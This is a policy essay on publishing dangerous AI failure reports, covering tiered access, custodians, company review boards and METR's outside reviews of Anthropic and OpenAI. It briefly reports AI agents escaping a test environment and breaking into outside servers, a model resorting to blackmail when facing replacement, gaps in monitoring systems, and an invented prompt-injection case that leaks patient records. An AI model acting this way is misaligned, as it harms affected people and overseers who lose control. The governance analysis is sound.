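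Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. Higher levels add usage logs, then identity checks, then approval of each use. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such environments to study patient records, for example OpenSAFELY in England, but not to train large AI models.

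Several of the safeguards are meant to avoid the failings of existing committees. Scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health for human genetic data have waited months for decisions, and some have found the results arbitrary or suspected bias against their line of research. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules, guaranteed response times and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then saves lives.

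The *Science* paper says, in a passage that Newsmax quotes, that biosecurity concerns should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. To help small laboratories, the companion paper suggests that the US Congress pay for a shared secure platform, and that usage fees could cover its running costs. This would spare a small American laboratory from building its own. The platform would offer much less to a laboratory in a poorer country, which might have to pay the fees and satisfy a foreign committee. A stronger safeguard would reserve free computing time for such laboratories and let their own national bodies vouch for them.

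The plan also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and spread, and that they would need to revise their levels if models learn to do more with less data.

A custodian can control access to AI tools as well as data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose similar tiers for the tools. They point out that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which is impossible once copies circulate freely.

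### Dividing up an AI failure report

The screening-tool team has close counterparts to the three kinds of file at IBBIS: 1,000 test requests, a record of which 300 got through, and perhaps code that writes new requests. It could divide its report like this.

| Part of the report | Who should get it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The general type of failure, the tool's version, the test dates and the failure rate | Everyone | Customers can decide how far to rely on the tool |
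| How the team chose requests and judged the results, with harmless examples | Everyone | Readers can judge whether the rate means anything |
| The 1,000 requests, with or without their results | Vetted researchers and owners of similar tools | They can repeat the test and look for the same gap elsewhere |
| Code that writes new requests | A few specialists, inside a secure system | It may keep working after the owner has blocked the original 300 |

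The third row merges two of IBBIS's categories because testing is much easier in AI. An attacker who wanted to know which redesigned sequences pass a DNA company's checks would have to place orders with a company that also vets its customers. Someone with the 1,000 unlabelled requests could send them all to a public chatbot, and about three in ten would work until the chatbot's owner fixed it, so removing the results would protect very little.

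Some defenders don't need the requests. The owner of a similar tool could give the custodian access to it, and the custodian could run the test and report the failure rate. The owner would learn whether its product had the same gap without anyone making another copy of the requests. If the test found failures, the owner would need to see them to repair the gap.

### Who could hold the files

The tool's owner already has the requests but should not control access, since it could turn away researchers who might embarrass it. The authors are a poor choice too, because they may change jobs, lose interest or favour their friends. Conferences can impose conditions on a paper, but their programme chairs change regularly, and the 2025 OpenReview leak is a reason not to keep such files on a review website.

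An independent nonprofit seems best, and the DNA screening field offers a possible model. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium that maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. Flaws in screening software tend to affect several tools at once, so the consortium's members have had to coordinate their response more than once. They have drawn up data-sharing agreements based on practice in computer security and are setting up a permanent working group for researchers who look for flaws and the people who maintain the tools.

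AI developers and outside researchers could form a similar group for flaws that several models share, as long as developers' staff had no vote on who may see the files.

Funding is a harder problem, because two graduate students could not endow a custodian for their paper as Microsoft could for its own. If every team had to fund its own scheme, tiered access would be an option mainly for large companies. Everyone else would have to publish everything or withhold material without an explanation anyone could test. Conferences could pay for a shared custodian out of registration fees. AI companies could also contribute to a common fund, provided they had no say over individual access requests.

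### Checking work that few people may see

Many computer science conferences run artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check the code, data and other materials behind a paper. USENIX now makes this part of its security symposium. For 2026, authors had to make their artifacts available when they submitted a paper and list them in an appendix titled "Open Science". They could withhold an artifact if they explained why in the appendix. One of USENIX's examples of a good reason is keeping an attack from people who might misuse it until defences are in place.

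This exception suits failure reports, but it offers no option between publishing an artifact and withholding it. USENIX accepts a paper on condition that any artifacts provided at submission stay publicly available. A team that wanted to show the 300 requests only to reviewers would therefore have no obvious way to do so. The safest course would be to withhold them from everyone, but reviewers would then have to take the central result on trust. USENIX also doesn't ask authors who withhold an artifact to name a custodian or set a date for reconsidering the decision.

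A conference could fix this by adding a third option for artifacts that only evaluators may see. For the screening-tool study, it might work as follows.

1. The team deposits the files with the custodian and prints a digital fingerprint of them in the paper. Any later change to the files would produce a different fingerprint, so the team couldn't quietly replace them.
2. Two evaluators with no stake in the tool sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the custodian's computers.
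3. They choose 200 of the 1,000 requests at random and send them to the version of the tool that the team tested.
4. A specialist reads some of the requests to confirm that they really are dangerous.
5. The evaluators publish the number that got through, the tool's version and the date, but none of the requests.

If the team's count is right and the tool behaves consistently, about 60 of the 200 requests should get through, and 95% of the time the number would fall between about 49 and 71. A result of 30 would call for an explanation. The evaluators should sample from all 1,000 requests, because rerunning only the successes couldn't show whether the team had miscounted the failures.

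The third step is the most likely to fail. By the time the evaluators start, the owner may have updated the tool and not want to restore the old version. When the team first reports the flaw, it should therefore ask the owner to keep a copy of the current version. If the owner refuses, the evaluators can inspect the team's original logs, but these are weaker evidence because the team produced them.

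### What restriction costs, and when it stops working

Even a good evaluation is narrower than open replication. Two evaluators can confirm that the team counted correctly, but they may miss a mistake that a hundred readers would have found. For failure reports, the loss is smaller than it looks, because an independent team can test the same claim with its own requests. That is a more demanding test, and it doesn't require the original files. The files matter most when the two teams get different answers and need to find out why.

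Confidentiality agreements can make it harder for researchers to publicly report errors they find in restricted files, so the agreements should guarantee their right to do so. An agreement could let the custodian remove operational detail from a critique, but not delay or reject it.

Favouritism is also a serious risk. A test based on recognisable institutions is easier for a professor at a famous university to pass than for an independent researcher, even if the rules allow exceptions. The problem is worse for critics of the paper who apply to IBBIS, because its technical lead co-wrote the paper. Giving reasons for each refusal is a good start, but rejected applicants also need to be able to appeal to someone outside the custodian, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for pathogen data.

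Sharing the files with more people increases the risk of a leak. If each person with a copy had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 10 copies and about 39% with 50. Hidden marks in each copy might identify the source, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that editing the data can remove them and that a malicious person could plant them to frame somebody else. Keeping the files on the custodian's computers is more reliable because researchers could use them without holding copies.

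A leak matters more when more people are ready to exploit it. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told WBHM that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. People try to get around the safeguards on AI systems far more often, so they would probably soon start using a leaked set of requests that get past them.

Attackers may not need a leak if they can rebuild the method from the open paper. The Paraphrase team built its process from public tools, so its restrictions could never stop a skilled specialist. Jake Beal, who worked on the project for the screening-software maker RTX BBN, accepts this in Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, saying there is "no point in trying to erect a door" behind people who are already in the room. The team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few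 hours might as well be given access. The restrictions are for people who lack that skill, and AI assistants are reducing their number.

Before publishing, authors can test whether withholding details would slow misuse. They could give a few trusted researchers who haven't seen the restricted files the open version of the paper and a capable AI model running on a secure computer, then time how long they take to produce a working method. If they need only an afternoon, the restrictions would inconvenience honest researchers and hardly slow anyone else. The authors should then cut more from the open version or, if the finding is already obvious to specialists and a fix is in place, release everything. If the researchers still haven't succeeded after several weeks, the restrictions are probably worth having for now.

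The answer will change as models improve. Diggans wants studies like the Paraphrase Project repeated every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. A custodian could repeat the reconstruction test on the same schedule and release any files that no longer give an attacker a head start.

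## Review inside AI companies

Conference chairs, ethics reviewers and custodians can act only on work sent to them. AI companies often publish failure reports on their own websites, where none of these people has a say. Some are blog posts, and others are part of a system card, which describes how the company tested a new model, or a risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models over several months. If the screening tool's own engineers had found the 300 successful requests, the company could have published the finding, trimmed it or said nothing.

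Companies sometimes publish embarrassing failures. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights one from the 186-page report. Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and found no attempt at concealment. That may well be right, but it was judging its own models, and outsiders can't rerun an incident as they could retest a public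 screening tool.

### What companies say about clearing research

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produce research that could help an attacker. None appears to have published the steps it follows to clear such work, who can stop a paper, or how many papers it has changed or withheld.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for withholding information about its safety work. Some of this information could be useful to malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI has referred to policies on handling sensitive information without describing them. As of 2022, DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues.

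Outsiders therefore know less about these companies' decisions than about those of the American Society for Microbiology, which has at least said that it never rejected a paper over dual-use concerns.

### A review board for catastrophic risk

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each leading AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board. The table shows how the board would work and how a company might adapt it if its own engineers had found the gap in the screening tool.

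| Question | The proposal | For the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the board? | The most important decisions about sharing papers, models or other information | The draft report, the 300 requests and any code |
| Who sits on it? | At least one person each from the technical safety, governance and security teams, with outside help where relevant | The same people, but nobody who built or sells the tool |
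| When do researchers consult it? | Early in a project, and again before publication | As soon as the first tests reveal a gap |
| How does it work? | Members skim each paper, exempt the harmless ones and study the rest, perhaps within two weeks | A quick check would send this report to full review |
| What can it recommend? | Full publication, partial publication or none | Publishing the failure rate without the requests |
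| Who decides? | The company's leaders, unless they make the board's decisions binding | The leaders, who would record their reasons if they overruled the board |

The quick check should keep the workload small. Wasil and colleagues expected a board to study only three to ten decisions in full. At the time, OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for the previous year. Companies that now also publish incident reports and long risk reports would probably have more to review.

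Before each major decision, researchers would also fill in a questionnaire. In its most useful exercise, they imagine that the release has led to a catastrophe and try to explain how. If their explanation is fairly plausible, they should look for another way to release the work. Wasil and colleagues warn that the questionnaire could create a false sense of safety if nobody seriously considers changing the plan.

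They also propose a way to delay publication without researchers losing credit. A team would put a dated copy of its paper in a private, encrypted archive, with a statement of why it was holding the paper back. It would publish when another team reported something similar, or after a set time. This makes sense for a discovery that would speed up AI development, which was their main concern, but it suits a failure report badly because users would remain exposed to the flaw while the paper was held back. The dated copy would still show when the company knew about the failure and what it thought the danger was.

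One weakness of the proposal as a check on the company is that board members are supposed to consider corporate interests along with catastrophic risks. If they weigh the two together, nobody can tell afterwards which one led them to withhold a passage. They should record the danger first and the company's interests separately, much as the Partnership on AI wanted conferences to separate a paper's merit from its risks.

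Board members also work for the people they advise. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that someone who opposes a publication the leaders want might fear retaliation. Someone who wants to publish a failure the leaders would prefer to hide could have the same fear. Wasil and colleagues want leaders to support the board openly, but a board made up only of employees would still depend on that support.

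### What METR could and couldn't publish

An outside reviewer has less to fear from the company's managers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, has become the main outside reviewer. Its largest review so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review was a risk assessment rather than a failure report, but it raised the same problem of how to publish a conclusion when the evidence is sensitive.

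From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

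Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

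Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

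A company can redact a paragraph both because it is dangerous and because it would help competitors, so it is more useful for a reviewer to ask whether the danger alone would justify the redaction than to ask which reason is sincere. If the paragraph describes a method of speeding up AI research, the answer depends on how dangerous faster progress by competitors would be, which people disagree about. The danger would justify redacting 300 requests that get weapons advice past a filter even if the company had no competitors.

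METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

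In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

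Leaving out the uncertainty is more troubling than leaving out the data. Telling readers that the factor might exceed two would have given a competitor almost nothing to work with, so danger is a poor explanation for the omission. Careless editing or a wish to sound reassuring could explain it. METR could find the difference only because it had access to both versions.

### The OpenAI dismissals

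An outside reader also needs employees who can explain the documents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR.

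*Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) gives OpenAI's account in full. The company says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter they later published. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns and says it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

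The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. The researchers say in the letter, described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

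Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published the rules or said what information the three mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about sharing information while doing authorised work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause trouble.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. According to METR's *Updates*, on 22 October it published the results of a three-week test that found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. This suggests that cooperation didn't stop altogether, although the test may have taken place before the dismissals. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. OpenAI explained the dismissals only in general terms, so employees unsure which disclosures had broken the rules might reasonably tell the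 next evaluator less.

### Motives to hide and motives to publicise

Other industries have concealed or disputed evidence that their products were dangerous. According to a 2025 draft state report described in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, tobacco and energy companies' privileged access to data left the public at a disadvantage, and independent risk assessments could have given policymakers better evidence. AI companies have an excuse that tobacco companies lacked, because some of their evidence really would be dangerous to publish.

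But the desire for publicity can also lead companies to release too much. Wasil and colleagues note that publishing research helps companies attract investment and talented staff. A report that a model broke into another company's computers raises doubts about the developer's control over it, but also advertises the model's capabilities. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and his colleagues were sincere.

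Sincere people can still publish too much detail when it makes a result more striking. An editor could ask whether defenders would lose anything if the company removed the most vivid example. The company should remove it if the only loss would be a less striking headline.

A company may have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down evidence of faster research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Evidence of faster research might have attracted investors, but it might also have alarmed regulators, so the share sale alone doesn't show which way the company would have wanted to slant the evidence.

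Disclosing failures can also put a company at a disadvantage, because critics who judge companies only by the failures they publish will favour those that publish nothing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it was about to be replaced. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* describes the backlash to this disclosure and warns that it could lead other companies to disclose less. In April 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

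### Telling a real hazard from a pretext

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate a justified redaction from a convenient one.

| Test | Suggests a real hazard | Suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| An independent person reads the full text | The reader agrees that the missing passage would help an attacker | The passage contains no method but would change a reader's view of the company |
| The company gives a reason for each redaction | It explains who could misuse the passage and how | It calls everything "confidential" |
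| Someone compares good news with bad | The company also withholds this kind of detail when the results are flattering | It withholds the detail only when a test goes badly |
| Someone checks what the company did about the flaw | It limited access to the material internally and started a repair | It told the public the flaw was dangerous but left it open |
| The company sets a date for reconsidering | It releases the passage or gives a new reason for keeping it back | The date passes without explanation |

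In an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR later reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that the company had redacted from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists a non-public supplement with an internal review and some results of internal monitoring. Readers can usually see where a report has been redacted, but they wouldn't know about a separate supplement unless someone told them.

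METR sometimes states how redactions affected its conclusions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted material was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Any company could ask its outside reviewer for such a statement, since it takes one sentence and reveals nothing to an attacker.

An outside reviewer's contract matters as much as its access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic announced in October 2026, after both it and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions from those in the upper two, who may question the redactions publicly as long as they don't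 reveal what was removed. Six METR employees have the highest level of access. The November assessment began under older terms, so it doesn't show how narrow the new redactions will be.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Careless detail could probably do the most harm in this area, so some control is reasonable. The public would also find a false claim of danger hardest to spot here. Anthropic could keep its power to remove operational detail and give up its power to block the whole review.

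METR is fairly independent by the field's standards. It relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. However, those companies give it extensive free access to their models and choose their own reviewers. A conference or government body could reduce the companies' influence by assigning reviewers from an approved list.

Each outside reader adds a risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff discuss the most sensitive projects only by codename. Attackers still stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reduce the risk by having outside readers work on its premises, as METR's staff can now do at Anthropic.

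In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a trusted reader's verdict isn't enough, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and can't develop standards from opaque judgements. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Her argument is most persuasive for evidence that exists only inside a company, such as records of incidents or research speed. It applies less to the screening tool, since an independent team could test the tool with its own requests.

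A company could at least make the secrecy temporary by setting a date to reconsider each redaction. It could review the passage when it had fixed the flaw, when someone else published the method, or after six months, whichever came first. McCandlish said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons of its redactions in the METR assessment, but his post gave no date for a decision.

None of these tests can expose a failure that the company never writes down. To learn about such a failure, an evaluator has to rely on employees who know what happened and feel free to talk. Companies should therefore publish rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and who must approve the disclosure. An employee accused of breaking the rules should get the accusation in writing, and the evaluator should be able to comment on whether what the employee shared was part of the agreed work.

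## Training researchers and reviewers

Nearly every check described so far depends on someone noticing that a paper is dangerous and knowing what to do about it, but many authors and reviewers have had no training in either.

### What security researchers want from ethics procedures

Hantke and colleagues conducted 20 interviews, half of them with junior researchers, and read 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025 and 37 review forms from the four leading computer security conferences. They also searched the conferences' papers for terms related to ethics and found them in 22.3% of those accepted in 2024. New ideas reached the field slowly. The Menlo Report came out in 2012, but no call for papers mentioned it until 2022.

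Interviewees named four kinds of goals for ethics procedures: preventing harm to the outside world, building awareness and shared norms among researchers, guiding individual authors and reviewers, and protecting the field's reputation. Two of the 20 interviewees thought conferences had already achieved their goals, and they were the only two who didn't mention changing the research community.

Hantke and colleagues identify a lack of ethics education as a major obstacle to further progress. Conferences often leave this education to universities, but only seven of the 20 interviewees reported any ethics training, including two of the ten junior researchers. Half the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year. One senior researcher said that programme chairs run too many experiments without evaluating them. Another compared strict enforcement to complicated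 password rules, which led people to reuse passwords.

The interviewees then rated seven proposals from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Proposal | Average score | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching material for each research method | 4.60 | Helps authors find problems they had missed | Some authors would only skim it |
| Outside ethics experts on committees | 4.60 | Brings in other perspectives | They may not understand the technical work |
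| Mentoring for new committee members | 4.25 | Spreads knowledge of the field's norms | Takes time, and mentors may pass on their biases |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 | Gives reviewers a common starting point | Reviewers are overworked, and those who care least would rush through it |
| One committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | Makes decisions more consistent | The conferences have separate management |
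| Published summaries of ethics discussions | 3.90 | Lets authors learn from past cases | Adds work and could reveal sensitive details |
| A badge for thorough ethical consideration | 2.45 | Rewards good examples | Nobody can define a fair standard |

These scores show only which ideas people liked, because Hantke and colleagues told them to ignore feasibility. People who agree to an interview about ethics may also be unusually interested in the subject. In 2025, USENIX tried one of the most popular ideas, pairing philosophers with technical members of its ethics committee, and two interviewees said this had worked well.

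Hantke and colleagues propose a steering body that would coordinate shared policies across conferences and advise on difficult projects while researchers are still designing them. As a first step, they opened a public wiki where people can read existing policies and discuss new ones. They also want conferences to share example papers and anonymised rejection decisions. For teaching about high-risk failure reports, invented cases are safer than real rejections, since even an anonymous account could lead readers to an unfixed flaw.

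### Biologists' training in misuse

Biologists have debated dual-use research much longer than AI researchers, but few learn about it as students. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity. Courses rarely covered dual-use research unless a student worked with agents on the US government's list, and even then the courses mainly taught how to prevent accidents.

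A later survey suggests that the gap persisted. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, analysed answers from 127 researchers at one US university in early 2022. Of those asked about each subject, 70% had received training on laboratory accidents, 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on the danger of publishing information that others could misuse. Each figure comes from a group of fewer than 40 people, and most participants did fairly low-risk work.

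Lack of concern doesn't explain the result, because 93% of the group asked about publishing information at least slightly agreed that considering the risk was their responsibility. Yet only four of the 22 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff in that group considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. A course that only urged researchers to take responsibility would repeat what most of them already believe. They need practice in recognising the problem and a routine for raising it.

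### Existing guides and courses

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* offers a short tutorial for people who review flagged papers. Reviewers look for a substantial ethical issue, connect it to a clause of the ACL code of ethics and suggest a remedy. The tutorial includes good and bad sample reviews. One bad review says only that a system will bias medical diagnoses. The concern may be right, but the reviewer doesn't say which clause the paper breaks or what the authors should change. In a good review, about software that guesses whether people are gay or transgender, the reviewer sees no way to make the system safe and asks the authors not to release the model, data or code.

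The tutorial defines a substantial issue as a risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition is weak for failure reports because half of the teams in the audit of hacking-agent papers released their code or prompts, so a reviewer might regard releasing a working attack as normal. Reviewers should ask how much the release would help an attacker, however common such releases are.

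Security researchers can use *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, which covers the first part of the analysis that USENIX requires. Its method has four steps:

1. State the problem and the research methods as soon as the project has a goal.
2. List the direct stakeholders, such as study participants and the people who maintain the software.
3. List the indirect stakeholders, such as users, the public and attackers who might read the paper.
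4. Repeat the exercise once the detailed design is ready, because new methods can expose new people.

The guide lists 13 types of stakeholder and uses four of its authors' own papers as worked examples. One risk it identifies is that attackers could use a tool for testing network software to find flaws in other products. It deliberately doesn't cover how to decide what to do about such dangers. Two of its examples describe the risk of misuse in identical words, although one paper presented a new testing tool and the other evaluated an existing technique. Students who did the same would produce the boilerplate that Hantke and colleagues' interviewees feared.

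Other material gives people more practice. *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues) describes a half-day session in which small groups criticise invented abstracts and discuss when to flag a paper. One of the nine abstracts is about attacks on language models. The organisers asked participants for feedback but do not report testing whether participants became better at flagging papers. The ACL Ethics Committee suggests case studies and simulated reviewing for people who want to become ethics reviewers. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes a university course, refined over four years, in which students learn partly by making teaching material for others.

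### Whether training changes conduct

*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications on teaching researchers to work honestly and responsibly. For each of four stages of an ethical decision, it counted how many publications claimed that teaching could improve that stage and how many claimed it could not.

| Stage | Publications claiming improvement | Publications claiming teaching can't improve it |
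|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the problem | 36 | 2 |
| Reasoning about it | 11 | 4 |
| Motivation to act well | 6 | 3 |
| Conduct | 13 | 8 |

The case for awareness is fairly strong, but the claims about conduct contradict each other. All 21 publications in the last row offered or cited evidence, but Crean and colleagues note that most studies of conduct rely on self-reports. They cite a survey in which 93% of participants considered themselves honest and trustworthy, while 73% admitted recently lying or cheating. Only three publications mentioned observing participants as a way to assess teaching.

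Individual studies have similar limits. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* tested a course about corporate funding of research. Participants' median knowledge score doubled from 2 to 4, and their confidence in managing the risks was still higher at follow-up. Their median rating of how likely they were to accept corporate money fell from 3 to 2 after the course but was back at 3 by the follow-up, although a statistical test found a small overall shift. The published statistics imply only 16 participants, and the study measured intentions rather than decisions.

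In *Research integrity in practice*, researchers who discussed ethical dilemmas in their teams said they had become more aware of such problems. One described switching to fewer interviews, partly to reduce the burden on participants. *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research* reports that earlier studies of ethics education found mixed results on misconduct.

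None of these studies directly measured whether trained researchers withheld dangerous material or told a company about a flaw. The studies support teaching people to recognise a problem, but conferences shouldn't relax their other checks just because authors have taken a course.

### A 90-minute course

Authors and reviewers could take the same course, since most reviewers also write papers. The course would have four short lessons, totaling 70 minutes, and a 20-minute group exercise.

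| Lesson | What participants practise | Mistake to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a high-risk failure report (20 minutes) | Deciding whether the details would materially help someone cause serious harm | Flagging every paper about an attack |
| Separating the finding from the operational detail (20 minutes) | Sorting the parts of a paper by who needs them | Removing the failure rate along with the method |
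| Deciding whom to tell, and when (15 minutes) | Listing everyone who could fix the flaw and proposing a publication date | Writing to one company just before the deadline |
| Justifying a flag (15 minutes) | Writing a short confidential note to the chairs | Writing only "dual use", or describing the dangerous file in a public review |

For the exercise, participants read about an invented paper in which a team tested an AI assistant that hospitals use to sort email. In 40 of 200 attempts, the team's messages made the assistant send patients' records to a stranger. The supplementary files contain the messages and a program that writes new ones. The team finished testing on 10 February but didn't write to the assistant's maker until 1 May, five days before the conference deadline. The maker hasn't replied. The assistant runs on another company's model, which several competing products also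 use.

The instructor compares the groups' answers with these:

1. **Is it a high-risk failure report?** Yes. Hospitals are using the product, nobody has reported a fix, and the program could help someone with little skill steal medical records.
2. **What can everyone see?** The general type of failure, the 20% success rate and advice on protecting records. The messages and the program should go only to people who need them for repairs or checking. Groups should debate whether to name the product before a fix, because that would warn hospitals but also guide attackers.
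3. **Whom should the team tell?** The assistant's maker and the developer of the underlying model, with help from a coordinating body to reach the competitors. The team should have done this in February, as soon as it could reproduce the failure.
4. **What should the reviewer write?** "The supplementary files appear to contain a working way to steal records from a product in use. The authors contacted its maker five days before submission and report no fix. Please restrict the files and ask who else has been told."

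The reviewer should send this note only to the chairs. It describes the harm, the evidence and the specific action requested, so the chairs can act without guessing what worried the reviewer.

Participants then read a second version of the paper, in which the maker has withdrawn the assistant, the messages come from an earlier publication, and the team has shown that current products block them. This version includes no program for writing new messages. The reviewer shouldn't flag it, even though its title and abstract might sound just as alarming. Without such cases, participants might learn that flagging a paper is always the safe answer.

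### Testing the course

A conference can't judge the course by counting flags before and after it, because the counts can change for other reasons. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* reports that reviewers flagged 391 papers for ACL's main conference in 2024, and 56 of those (14%) received an ethics review. In 2025 they flagged 262, and 154 (59%) received one. ACL Rolling Review's advice on avoiding false flags doesn't clearly explain the increase. It was published in February 2024, but at EMNLP, another major language-technology conference later that year, only 73 of 369 flagged papers (20%) received an ethics review. Different chairs may also have applied different standards.

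A trial with random assignment would avoid this problem. *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) describes such a trial of research ethics training. University staff and current or prospective ethics committee members all attended two seminars, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two forms of online teaching.

A conference could recruit 300 reviewers and give half of them the course. The other half would spend 90 minutes reading the existing guidelines, to separate the effect of the teaching from that of the extra time. A month later, both groups would judge 14 new invented papers, four dangerous and ten that only looked dangerous. Specialists would agree on the right answers beforehand.

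The trial would need to report two results separately:

- **Detection rate:** the share of dangerous papers that reviewers flagged.
- **False-flag rate:** the share of harmless papers that they flagged.

Suppose the course raised detection from 50% to 65% and left false flags at 10%. With 150 reviewers in each group, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the difference in detection and two for the difference in false flags. The real margins would be somewhat wider, because a cautious reviewer tends to flag many papers.

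Even a small increase in false flags could matter at a real conference. In the earlier screening example, 20 of 10,000 papers are dangerous. At the better detection rate, reviewers would find three more of them, but they would also flag about 100 more harmless papers for each percentage point increase in the false-flag rate. The conference should therefore decide before the trial how large an increase it would accept.

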